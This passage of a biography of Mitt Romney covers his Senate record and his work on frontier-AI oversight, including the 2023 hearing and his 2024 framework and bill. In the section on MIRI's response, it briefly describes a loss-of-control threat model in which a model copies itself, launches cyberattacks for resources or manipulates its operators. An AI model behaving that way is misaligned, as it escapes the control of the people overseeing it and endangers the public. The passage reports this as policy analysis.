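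He did this most successfully on China. His East Asia subcommittee covered US relations across the region, including trade and foreign aid, as well as cybersecurity and space policy worldwide, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Membership and Jurisdiction of Subcommittees* (2023). Romney thought the United States was responding to China piecemeal. In December 2021 the annual defense bill passed with his amendment requiring the president to write a "grand strategy" for competing with China. KSL's *Senate bill includes Romney measure requiring US to craft grand strategy* reports that the amendment also set up a board of outside experts to challenge the existing strategy's assumptions. A law can require a president to write a strategy but not to follow it, so the amendment's effect on policy is hard to judge.

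Some politicians wanted American athletes to boycott the 2022 Winter Olympics in Beijing over China's treatment of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. Romney, who had run the 2002 Winter Olympics in Salt Lake City, argued in March 2021 that this would punish the athletes, and that the United States should keep its diplomats and officials at home instead. President Joe Biden announced such a diplomatic boycott that December, though human rights groups and other members of Congress had also called for one.

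The Emerging Threats subcommittee, chaired by Democrat Maggie Hassan, looked for wasteful spending and examined new dangers to national security and how well the government had prepared for them, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Dr. Paul, Peters Announce Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Subcommittee Chairs*. The work on new dangers gave Romney a reason to take up artificial intelligence in 2023.

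### Laws written in small groups

Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, and neither party held more than 53 seats during Romney's term. This gave influence to small groups of senators from both parties, who could agree on a text in private and bring it to their leaders with the votes already secured. In December 2020 Romney belonged to a group that proposed $908 billion in pandemic relief after months of deadlock, and Congress passed a package of about that size within weeks. He supported four major bipartisan laws in 2021 and 2022 but helped write only two.

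Romney was most involved in the 2021 infrastructure law, as one of five Republicans and five Democrats who negotiated its outline with the White House. It provided about $550 billion in new spending on roads, railways, water systems, power lines and broadband. It also created a commission on wildfire policy that Romney had proposed with Democrat Mark Kelly of Arizona. The Senate passed the bill 69 to 30, with 19 Republicans in favor. Utah's other senator, Mike Lee, voted against it, and many conservatives objected to the cost. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the bill would add $256 billion to deficits over ten years. The negotiators replied that the estimate left out some of their savings, such as unspent pandemic money. The estimate was still awkward for Romney, who had warned about the national debt for years.

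He also belonged to the group of 16 senators, led by Republican Susan Collins and Democrat Joe Manchin, that wrote the Electoral Count Reform Act. The act replaced parts of an 1887 law on how Congress counts the electoral votes for president. The old law was so vague that Trump could claim in January 2021 that Vice President Mike Pence had the power to reject states' results. The new law makes clear that the vice president's role is ceremonial. It also requires one-fifth of each chamber, instead of one senator and one representative, to support an objection before Congress will debate it. Congress passed the act in December 2022 as part of a large spending bill, which Romney voted for.

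Romney had a smaller part in the 2022 gun law, which followed the murder of 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Four other senators led the negotiations. Romney was one of ten Republicans who endorsed their outline before the bill was written, exactly the number the 50 Democrats needed to reach 60 votes. The law added checks on gun buyers under 21, barred more people convicted of domestic violence from owning guns, and paid for mental health care and state crisis programs. It was much weaker than the ban on assault weapons that Romney had signed in Massachusetts.

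Romney was one of 12 Republican senators who voted for the Respect for Marriage Act in November 2022, though he did not negotiate it. The act requires the federal government to recognize same-sex marriages and each state to recognize those performed in other states. Religious organizations need not provide services for weddings they object to. The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints supported the bill because of such protections, and its support made a yes vote easier for a senator from Utah. In 2011 Romney had pledged to seek a constitutional amendment banning same-sex marriage. In 2022 he said he still believed in traditional marriage, but that same-sex couples had relied on the existing law and deserved certainty.

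Romney remained a conservative on most other questions. He voted to confirm Amy Coney Barrett to the Supreme Court eight days before the 2020 election, though many Democrats had hoped he would insist on waiting. But in 2022 he was one of three Republicans who voted to confirm Ketanji Brown Jackson, a year after he had opposed her nomination to a lower court.

### The child benefit that failed

Romney's most ambitious proposal of his own was the Family Security Act of February 2021. It would have paid parents $350 a month for each child under six and $250 for each older child, up to $1,250 per family, with smaller payments for high earners. Parents needed earnings to claim the existing child tax credit, so the poorest families got the least from it. Romney's benefit would also have gone to parents with no income. The Niskanen Center, a think tank that worked on the idea, estimated that it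 would cut child poverty by about a third.

To pay for the benefit without adding to the debt, Romney proposed ending the main federal cash welfare program, the deduction for state and local taxes and a tax break for single parents, and shrinking a tax credit for low-paid workers. Democrats from high-tax states wanted to keep the deduction, and critics on the left calculated that some single parents would lose money overall. Republicans objected more to the principle of paying parents who did not work. Lee and Rubio called such payments "welfare assistance" and feared that they would discourage work.

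In March, Democrats passed a similar benefit, for one year and without Romney's spending cuts, as part of a pandemic relief bill that Romney voted against. In 2022 he tried again, this time with two Republican co-sponsors, Richard Burr and Steve Daines. The new version required a family to earn $10,000 a year to get the full amount, so one earning $5,000 would get half. This partly answered Lee and Rubio's objection but gave up much of the help for the poorest children. The Senate never voted on the plan. Romney had neither the ten Republicans nor the majority of Democrats he usually relied on to pass legislation.

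### The first impeachment trial

In December 2019 the House of Representatives impeached Trump for abuse of power and obstruction of Congress. It charged him with holding back military aid to Ukraine to make its government investigate Biden, then a likely opponent in the 2020 election, and with telling officials to ignore the House's demands for evidence. Romney and Collins were the only Republicans who voted to hear witnesses at the Senate trial. Romney wanted testimony from John Bolton, Trump's former national security adviser, and said he had hoped it might give him a reason to acquit.

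On February 5, 2020, Romney announced that he would vote to convict Trump of abuse of power. "The president's purpose was personal and political," he said in a speech reprinted by the Addison Independent (2020). He also answered the main arguments of Trump's lawyers. They had argued that a president could be removed only for breaking a criminal law, but Romney said the framers had not intended that limit. They had said Biden's conduct justified an investigation, but Romney saw no evidence of a crime by Biden or his son Hunter, who had held a well-paid post at a Ukrainian gas company. They had also asked the Senate to leave the matter to voters, but the Constitution gives the decision to senators. Fortune (2020) reported that Romney described himself as "profoundly religious" and said his oath before God bound him to be impartial.

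Romney voted to acquit on the obstruction charge because the House had not gone to court to enforce its demands. The Senate acquitted Trump by 52 to 48 on abuse of power and 53 to 47 on obstruction. Conviction required 67 votes. Romney was the first senator to vote to convict a president of his own party, and no Republican senator came to hear his speech, according to The Hill's *Romney breaks ranks with GOP, will vote to convict Trump*.

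Some Republicans, including McDaniel, said that Trump had done nothing wrong. Lamar Alexander, a senator from Tennessee, made a better argument for acquittal. He accepted that Trump had asked for the investigation and called the request inappropriate, but thought it was not serious enough for removal and that voters should judge it in the election nine months later. This argument is reasonable for most presidential misconduct but less convincing when the charge is that the president tried to corrupt that same election, which was Romney's point. Other Republicans correctly noted that Ukraine got its money without announcing an investigation, but the White House released the aid only after learning of a whistleblower's complaint.

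Trump said the next day that he disliked people who used their faith to justify doing wrong. Several Republican organizations outside Utah censured Romney, but the reaction in Utah was milder. Jason Perry, director of the University of Utah's Hinckley Institute of Politics, thought the vote pleased the state's Democrats more than it disappointed its Republicans. Ryan Williams, Romney's former spokesman, told WBUR (2020) that the vote made no political sense and came from his personal values. Romney would not face voters again until 2024, which reduced the risk, but it is hard to see what he stood to gain.

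### January 6 and the second trial

Romney did not vote for Trump in 2020 and was the first Republican senator to congratulate Biden on winning. When Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol on January 6, 2021, to stop Congress from confirming the result, police officer Eugene Goodman turned Romney back from a corridor that led toward them. That night Romney told the Senate that Trump had deliberately misinformed his supporters, and that members who still objected to the result would be remembered as "complicit in an unprecedented attack against our democracy."

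The House impeached Trump again a week later, for inciting an insurrection. On February 13, the Senate voted 57 to 43 to convict, ten votes short of the required two-thirds. Seven Republicans, including Romney, voted guilty. Romney cited Trump's speech to the crowd and also said that Trump had pressed Georgia's secretary of state to falsify the state's results, had known of threats of violence on January 6, and had failed to protect the Capitol and the vice president.

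Most Republican senators argued that the Senate could not try a president who had already left office. Mitch McConnell, their leader, agreed and voted to acquit, although he held Trump "practically and morally responsible" for the riot. Scholars disagree about the constitutional question, but the House had impeached Trump while he was still president, and McConnell had declined to call the Senate back early for a trial. If the Senate had convicted Trump, it could have barred him from holding office again.

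The second vote caused Romney more trouble in Utah. The state party at first defended him, praising "diversity of thought" among its senators, since Lee had voted to acquit. But Republicans in Weber County censured Romney in April, and delegates booed him at the state convention on May 1. Don Guymon, who wrote a convention motion to censure him, argued that Romney's first vote had encouraged Democrats to keep pursuing Trump. The motion failed 798 to 711. Romney later told his biographer, McKay Coppins, that he was paying $5,000 a day for security to protect his family.

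### Retirement and a change of mind on taxes

On September 13, 2023, Romney announced that he would not run again. He was 76 and would have been in his mid-eighties by the end of a second term, and he said it was time for a new generation of leaders. He also urged Trump and Biden to step aside. He expected a second term to be less productive than his first because House Republicans were divided and he thought neither Trump nor Biden would lead on problems such as the debt. He admitted that his wing of the Republican Party had become small, but denied that he was leaving for fear of losing. Challengers were already preparing to run against him. John Curtis, a Republican congressman from Utah, succeeded him in January 2025.

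Romney also tried to address the debt. In 2019 he and Manchin proposed a bill to create special bipartisan committees to keep Social Security, Medicare and other federal trust funds from running out of money. Opponents saw this as a way to cut benefits without taking the blame, and the bill never passed.

He returned to the subject in December 2025 with a New York Times article, which the Salt Lake Tribune reprinted as *Tax the rich, like me* (Romney, 2025). Social Security's trust fund was projected to run out in 2034, which would cut benefits by about 23%. Romney wanted to reduce benefits for better-off future retirees and raise the age at which benefits start as people live longer. He now also wanted high earners to pay more payroll tax, a change he had long opposed. The tax applied only to the first $176,100 of wages.

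Romney's main target was a rule on inherited assets. When someone dies, the tax system treats the heirs as if they had bought the assets at their current value, so nobody pays tax on the earlier gain. Romney imagined Elon Musk buying Tesla shares for $1 billion and leaving them to his heirs when they were worth $500 billion. At the 24% rate Romney used, the government would lose about $120 billion in tax. He proposed ending the rule only for estates above $100 million, so that family farms would still benefit from it. He also proposed closing several tax breaks for real estate.

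*Mitt Romney says the U.S. is on a cliff* (Smith, 2025) called the article a reversal, which is only partly right. As a candidate in 2012, Romney had already proposed limiting benefits for wealthier retirees, raising the retirement age and closing tax loopholes. At the time, though, he wanted to use the money from the loopholes to cut income tax rates by a fifth, and he wanted to abolish the estate tax.

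Economists told the Deseret News (2025) that Romney's proposed tax increases would do the economy more harm than the revenue was worth, while Romney thought most of them would have little effect on growth. Critics on the left mostly liked the proposals but not their timing. The journalist David Sirota, quoted in Common Dreams' *Mitt "47%" Romney's Post-Career Call to Tax the Rich*, said that Romney had "fortified the rigged tax system" when he had real power. Romney's Senate record gives this some support. In 2021 he opposed a Democratic plan to tax billionaires each year on gains from assets they hadn't sold, warning that they would move their money from shares into things like paintings and ranches.

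Gardner (2025), in *‘Tax the Rich,’ Says … Mitt Romney?*, recalled that Romney had benefited from the tax treatment of carried interest. This is the share of a fund's profits that goes to its managers, and the government taxes much of it as investment gains instead of wages. Romney paid about 14% in federal income tax on $21.7 million in 2010, largely because his income came from investments and carried interest. In his own article, Romney named carried interest among the tax breaks Congress should look at next.

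## Artificial intelligence in his Senate work and after (2023–2026)

Romney's last project in the Senate concerned frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time. A general model can write software, give medical advice and explain chemistry, so its developer cannot easily limit what people use it for. Romney worried mainly that terrorists and hostile governments would use such models to make weapons.

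### The September 2023 hearing

On September 19, 2023, six days after Romney announced his retirement, the Emerging Threats subcommittee held a hearing on technology and national security. Romney was its ranking member, and his staff had helped the chair, Maggie Hassan, prepare the hearing. According to the transcript, *Advanced Technology* (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, 2023), he said in his opening statement that he was "more terrified about AI" than hopeful. He also expected benefits, and mentioned a study by his first employer, the Boston Consulting Group, in which consultants with access to AI mostly did better work than those without it.

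Romney listed four ideas he had heard for reducing the dangers: an international agreement, a new federal agency, expert testing of models before their release, and tracking the powerful chips that AI needs. He did not know whether the agreement or the chip tracking was realistic.

Jeff Alstott of the RAND Corporation, a research organization that often works for the government, gave the most alarming testimony. He said that existing AI could help terrorists plan biological attacks, and that without safeguards one person might eventually be able to start a pandemic that killed millions. A nuclear bomb requires fissile material, which is very hard to get even for someone who knows how to build one, but a virus multiplies in human cells, so the main obstacle to a biological attack has been know-how, which AI could supply.

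Dewey Murdick, who directed Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, was less worried about this. He thought the information was already easy to find and that other measures probably mattered more, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, which Alstott also recommended. RAND was then comparing teams that planned biological attacks with and without AI. In January 2024 it reported no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were, which supports Murdick's view, at least for the models of 2023.

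Romney told the witnesses that he understood about half of their recommendations, perhaps less. He thought it unreasonable to expect senators to work out the technical safeguards and draft a bill: "It is just not going to happen." He said a chief executive would first put someone in charge, who would then hire experts on each threat. He asked who should be in charge, how the government could get from no safeguards to the ones the witnesses wanted, and how much time it had.

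Alstott thought existing agencies could handle most uses of AI, as the Transportation Department does with self-driving cars. But no agency had clear authority to stop a company from releasing a model that would predictably lead to millions of deaths. Congress could give that power to an independent agency or to the Department of Homeland Security, Commerce or Energy.

Murdick wanted to begin with smaller steps, such as collecting reports of harm, training auditors and listing the powers that agencies already had. He said the government needed to start collecting those reports immediately but probably had some time to prepare for superintelligent systems.

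Gregory Allen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compared AI to electricity, which caused constant fires and electrocutions until companies and government agencies made it safe. He warned that the government had far too few people who understood AI. At the end of the hearing, he apologized to Romney for not fully answering his questions and said a new agency, or a new office within an existing one, was worth considering.

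Romney also asked what American rules could achieve if other countries ignored them. Allen had suggested that software for making fake videos should leave out the faint flush that each heartbeat sends through a real face, so that computers could detect the fakes. Romney pointed out that China, Russia and Iran would soon be able to make software that included it. Allen agreed, but said the rule would still stop amateurs, who depend on software that other people write. The law Romney later proposed had the same limit, since it could make American models harder to misuse but could not stop a foreign government from training its own.

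At his East Asia subcommittee's hearing on surveillance by authoritarian states, Romney said he knew of no way to stop them other than developing better tools, as Beal-Cvetko reported in *Mitt Romney says US tech supremacy key to countering authoritarian repression*. This helps explain why his AI proposals combined safeguards with promises to protect the American lead.

### The 2024 framework

On April 16, 2024, Romney and three other senators, Democrat Jack Reed, Republican Jerry Moran and independent Angus King, published an outline for federal oversight of frontier models (Office of Senator Angus King, *King, Colleagues Unveil Bipartisan Framework to Identify, Minimize Artificial Intelligence Risks*, 2024). They sent it to the leaders of the Senate's AI working group and invited public comments. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, a release from Reed's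 office, called the outline the first congressional framework to deal exclusively with extreme risks. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had already proposed licensing for advanced models in 2023.

The full text, archived as AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), covers models that were trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations and are either general-purpose or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. The computing threshold comes from President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The sponsors meant the framework to cover only models more advanced than any that then existed.

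The framework defined the extreme risks as AI help with biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attacks, and proposed duties at three stages:

- **Hardware.** Companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing power for AI would report big purchases or heavy use, and would check who their customers were, especially foreign ones.
- **Development.** Developers would notify the government before they began training a frontier model. They would build in safeguards against the four risks and protect the model from theft and leaks.
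- **Deployment.** Developers would need a license before release. A low-risk model might get a license for open-source release, which lets anyone download it, while a riskier one might go only to vetted customers.

The senators left open who would grant the licenses. Their options were the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, a new agency, or a new interagency body modeled on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign takeovers of American companies for threats to national security. The sponsors wanted the overseer to employ AI engineers and experts on the four kinds of weapons, as Romney had suggested at the hearing.

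### Misuse, loss of control and licensing

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that studies the dangers of smarter-than-human AI, called the framework "an excellent first step." However, MIRI (2024) told Romney's office that the framework dealt with people misusing AI and left out loss of control, in which developers can no longer control what a model does. Such a model might copy itself to another computer, launch a cyberattack to get more resources or manipulate the people running it, even if all its users meant well. This could happen during training or while only the company's staff had access, too early for a test just before release to catch, so MIRI also wanted tests during development.

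It admitted that such tests would be hard to design. To test for misuse, examiners can ask experts which actions would be most dangerous, then check whether a non-expert can carry them out with the model's help. To test for loss of control, they must find out everything the model can do, and nobody had a reliable way to do that.

MIRI also warned that a fixed threshold would soon miss dangerous models, because the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that required 10<sup>26</sup> operations in early 2024 would need only an eighth as many two years later, and the rules would no longer cover it. So MIRI wanted the regulator to be able to change the threshold quickly. It also wanted outside audits, so that companies would not be "grading their own homework."

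Others opposed licensing altogether, though not always in response to Romney's proposal. Chris Padilla, IBM's head of government affairs, said that developers and users should be liable in court for the harm they cause, according to Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say*. He also argued that open-source models were safer because many outside developers could look for flaws. Liability works for ordinary harms, but no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic, so the threat of a lawsuit might not make it careful enough. Outsiders can find flaws in an open-source model, but its developer cannot recall copies already downloaded.

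Free-market groups objected to the burden of regulation. Americans for Prosperity's *Congress should not create Sam Altman’s regulatory moat for AI*, written after a 2023 Senate hearing with OpenAI's chief executive, argued that licenses would slow innovation, weaken competition and help China catch up. Romney's framework partly avoided the harm to competition, because only companies that could afford enormous training runs would need a license. It did less to prevent delays, since it set no deadline for the government's decision. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Rules for Robots* warned against writing rules before understanding the problem, and Romney's own remarks at the hearing lend that warning some support.

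In May 2024 Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, issued a plan for AI legislation that barely mentioned extreme risks, but Romney kept raising them. In June he told Roll Call that an AI law was unlikely that year "because we move as slow as molasses." Deseret News (2024) reported that in two speeches in Utah that October, he named AI among his greatest worries for the country, along with the national debt.

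### The 2024 bill

On December 19, 2024, Romney introduced the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) with Reed, Moran, King and Hassan. Exactly fifteen months earlier, he had said that senators could not draft such a bill. The bill cites the 2023 hearing for the point that the government might lack the authority to deal with dangerous general-purpose models, which Alstott had argued in reply to Romney's question.

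The bill kept the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold and added radiological threats to the four extreme risks. It covered general-purpose models and models designed for work in biology, chemistry, radioactive materials, nuclear development or cybersecurity, if people in the United States could use them. The secretary of commerce would advise Congress at least every two years on whether to change this definition. The regulator could not change the threshold itself, as MIRI had wanted.

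The sponsors chose the Commerce Department as the overseer. It would set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office, led by a Senate-confirmed official with national security experience. The office could hire up to 50 people outside the usual civil service rules, including pay rules, and other agencies would lend it staff. These provisions addressed the shortage of expertise that Allen had described. The bill authorized $50 million for the work.

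A developer that wanted to release a covered model would go through the following process:

1. The developer would test the model using an evaluation designed by the office. The test would measure how far the model increased the danger compared with what a person could do without any covered model.
2. The developer would send the office the results and a notice that it planned to release the model.
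3. The office could then open a review, which it would have to finish within 90 days of accepting the notice. It would grade the results by a standard method and could ask for more information.
4. The office could prohibit the release if it found that the developer had not done enough to reduce one of the five risks to national security. It would have to explain its decision.
5. The developer could ask for a second review or appeal to the secretary of commerce. Each would take up to 90 days.

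Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could go to prison for up to ten years. Breaking any of the bill's requirements could bring a fine of up to $1 million a day.

The bill's biggest change from the framework was to drop the license requirement for developers. They could release a model unless the office stopped them, which the sponsors called a "presumption of approval" in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, an announcement from Senator Maggie Hassan's office. The text did not clearly require developers to wait for the review to end, although later regulations could have settled the timing. In the same announcement, Moran said the group had heard from the tech industry, government and others before writing the bill.

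The sponsors also dropped the different levels of license and the duty to notify the government before training. Developers would still have to follow federal standards for cybersecurity and for reducing the five risks during training.

The hardware rules became narrower too. Cloud computing companies and sellers of advanced chips would have to check the identity of foreign customers, but not report every large purchase. Owners would have to report the location of any data center capable of 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second, which at full speed could train a model at the threshold in about twelve days.

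The bill left out MIRI's main recommendation. It barred the office from requiring developers to use its evaluation to test for anything beyond the five risks, and it defined the danger by what a person could do with a model. The office would only study new risks and report on them to Congress every two years. Companies would run the test themselves, with no outside auditor. In April, Romney had spoken of risks to "our humanity at large" as well as to national security, but his December statement mentioned only national security. Focusing on weapons may have made the bill easier for other senators to support, but it excluded dangers that arise before a model's release or without a malicious user.

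The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024) praised the bill the next day. Romney described the bill as a starting point for Congress and the incoming Trump administration. He had two weeks left in office, and the bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

### Later federal proposals

In September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a stricter bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers of advanced models to take part in an Energy Department testing program before release. The program would examine misuse and also loss of control, which the 2024 bill did not cover. The two senators had proposed their own licensing system before Romney published his framework, so their bill probably draws more on that proposal than on his.

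In June 2026, six House members, including Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft includes a moratorium on state AI laws, with exceptions for generally applicable laws and rules on how people use or deploy AI, according to 860 AM The Answer's *Proposal to regulate AI development at federal level gets chilly reception*. Romney's bill had left state laws alone. Ted Lieu, a senior House Democrat who shared Romney's concern about AI-assisted weapons, opposed the draft.

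President Donald Trump issued an executive order on frontier AI the same week, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. The order called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, according to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare. Officials went further in the same month as the order, effectively restricting the release of Anthropic's most advanced models and asking OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI* described this as licensing in practice. The administration reportedly completed the voluntary framework in August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

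The 2024 bill would also have let the government stop a release, but under published rules. It limited the grounds for refusal, set a deadline, and gave companies the right to an explanation and an appeal. Each year, the office would have told Congress how many models it had reviewed and the results. The administration's framework applies to "covered frontier models," a term close to the one in Romney's bill, but such wording is common in legislation and does not show that officials borrowed from him.

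### Romney's criticism in 2026

On November 24, 2026, days after Trump said he had agreed with China on unspecified "joint guardrails" for AI, Romney criticized US policy in a post on X. He wrote that, to stay ahead of China, the country had rushed AI along without safeguards while selling China the chips it would need to get ahead. "Smells of profit, corruption and perhaps worse," he added (Adams, 2026, *As US pushes to 'win' AI race*).

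The Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, then reversed that decision in July. In December 2025 Trump said he would also allow sales of the more powerful H200, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government. That decision supports Romney's complaint about profit and conflicts with the aim of staying ahead, but he offered no evidence of corruption. His own bill would have made chip sellers check their foreign customers but would not have banned sales to China.
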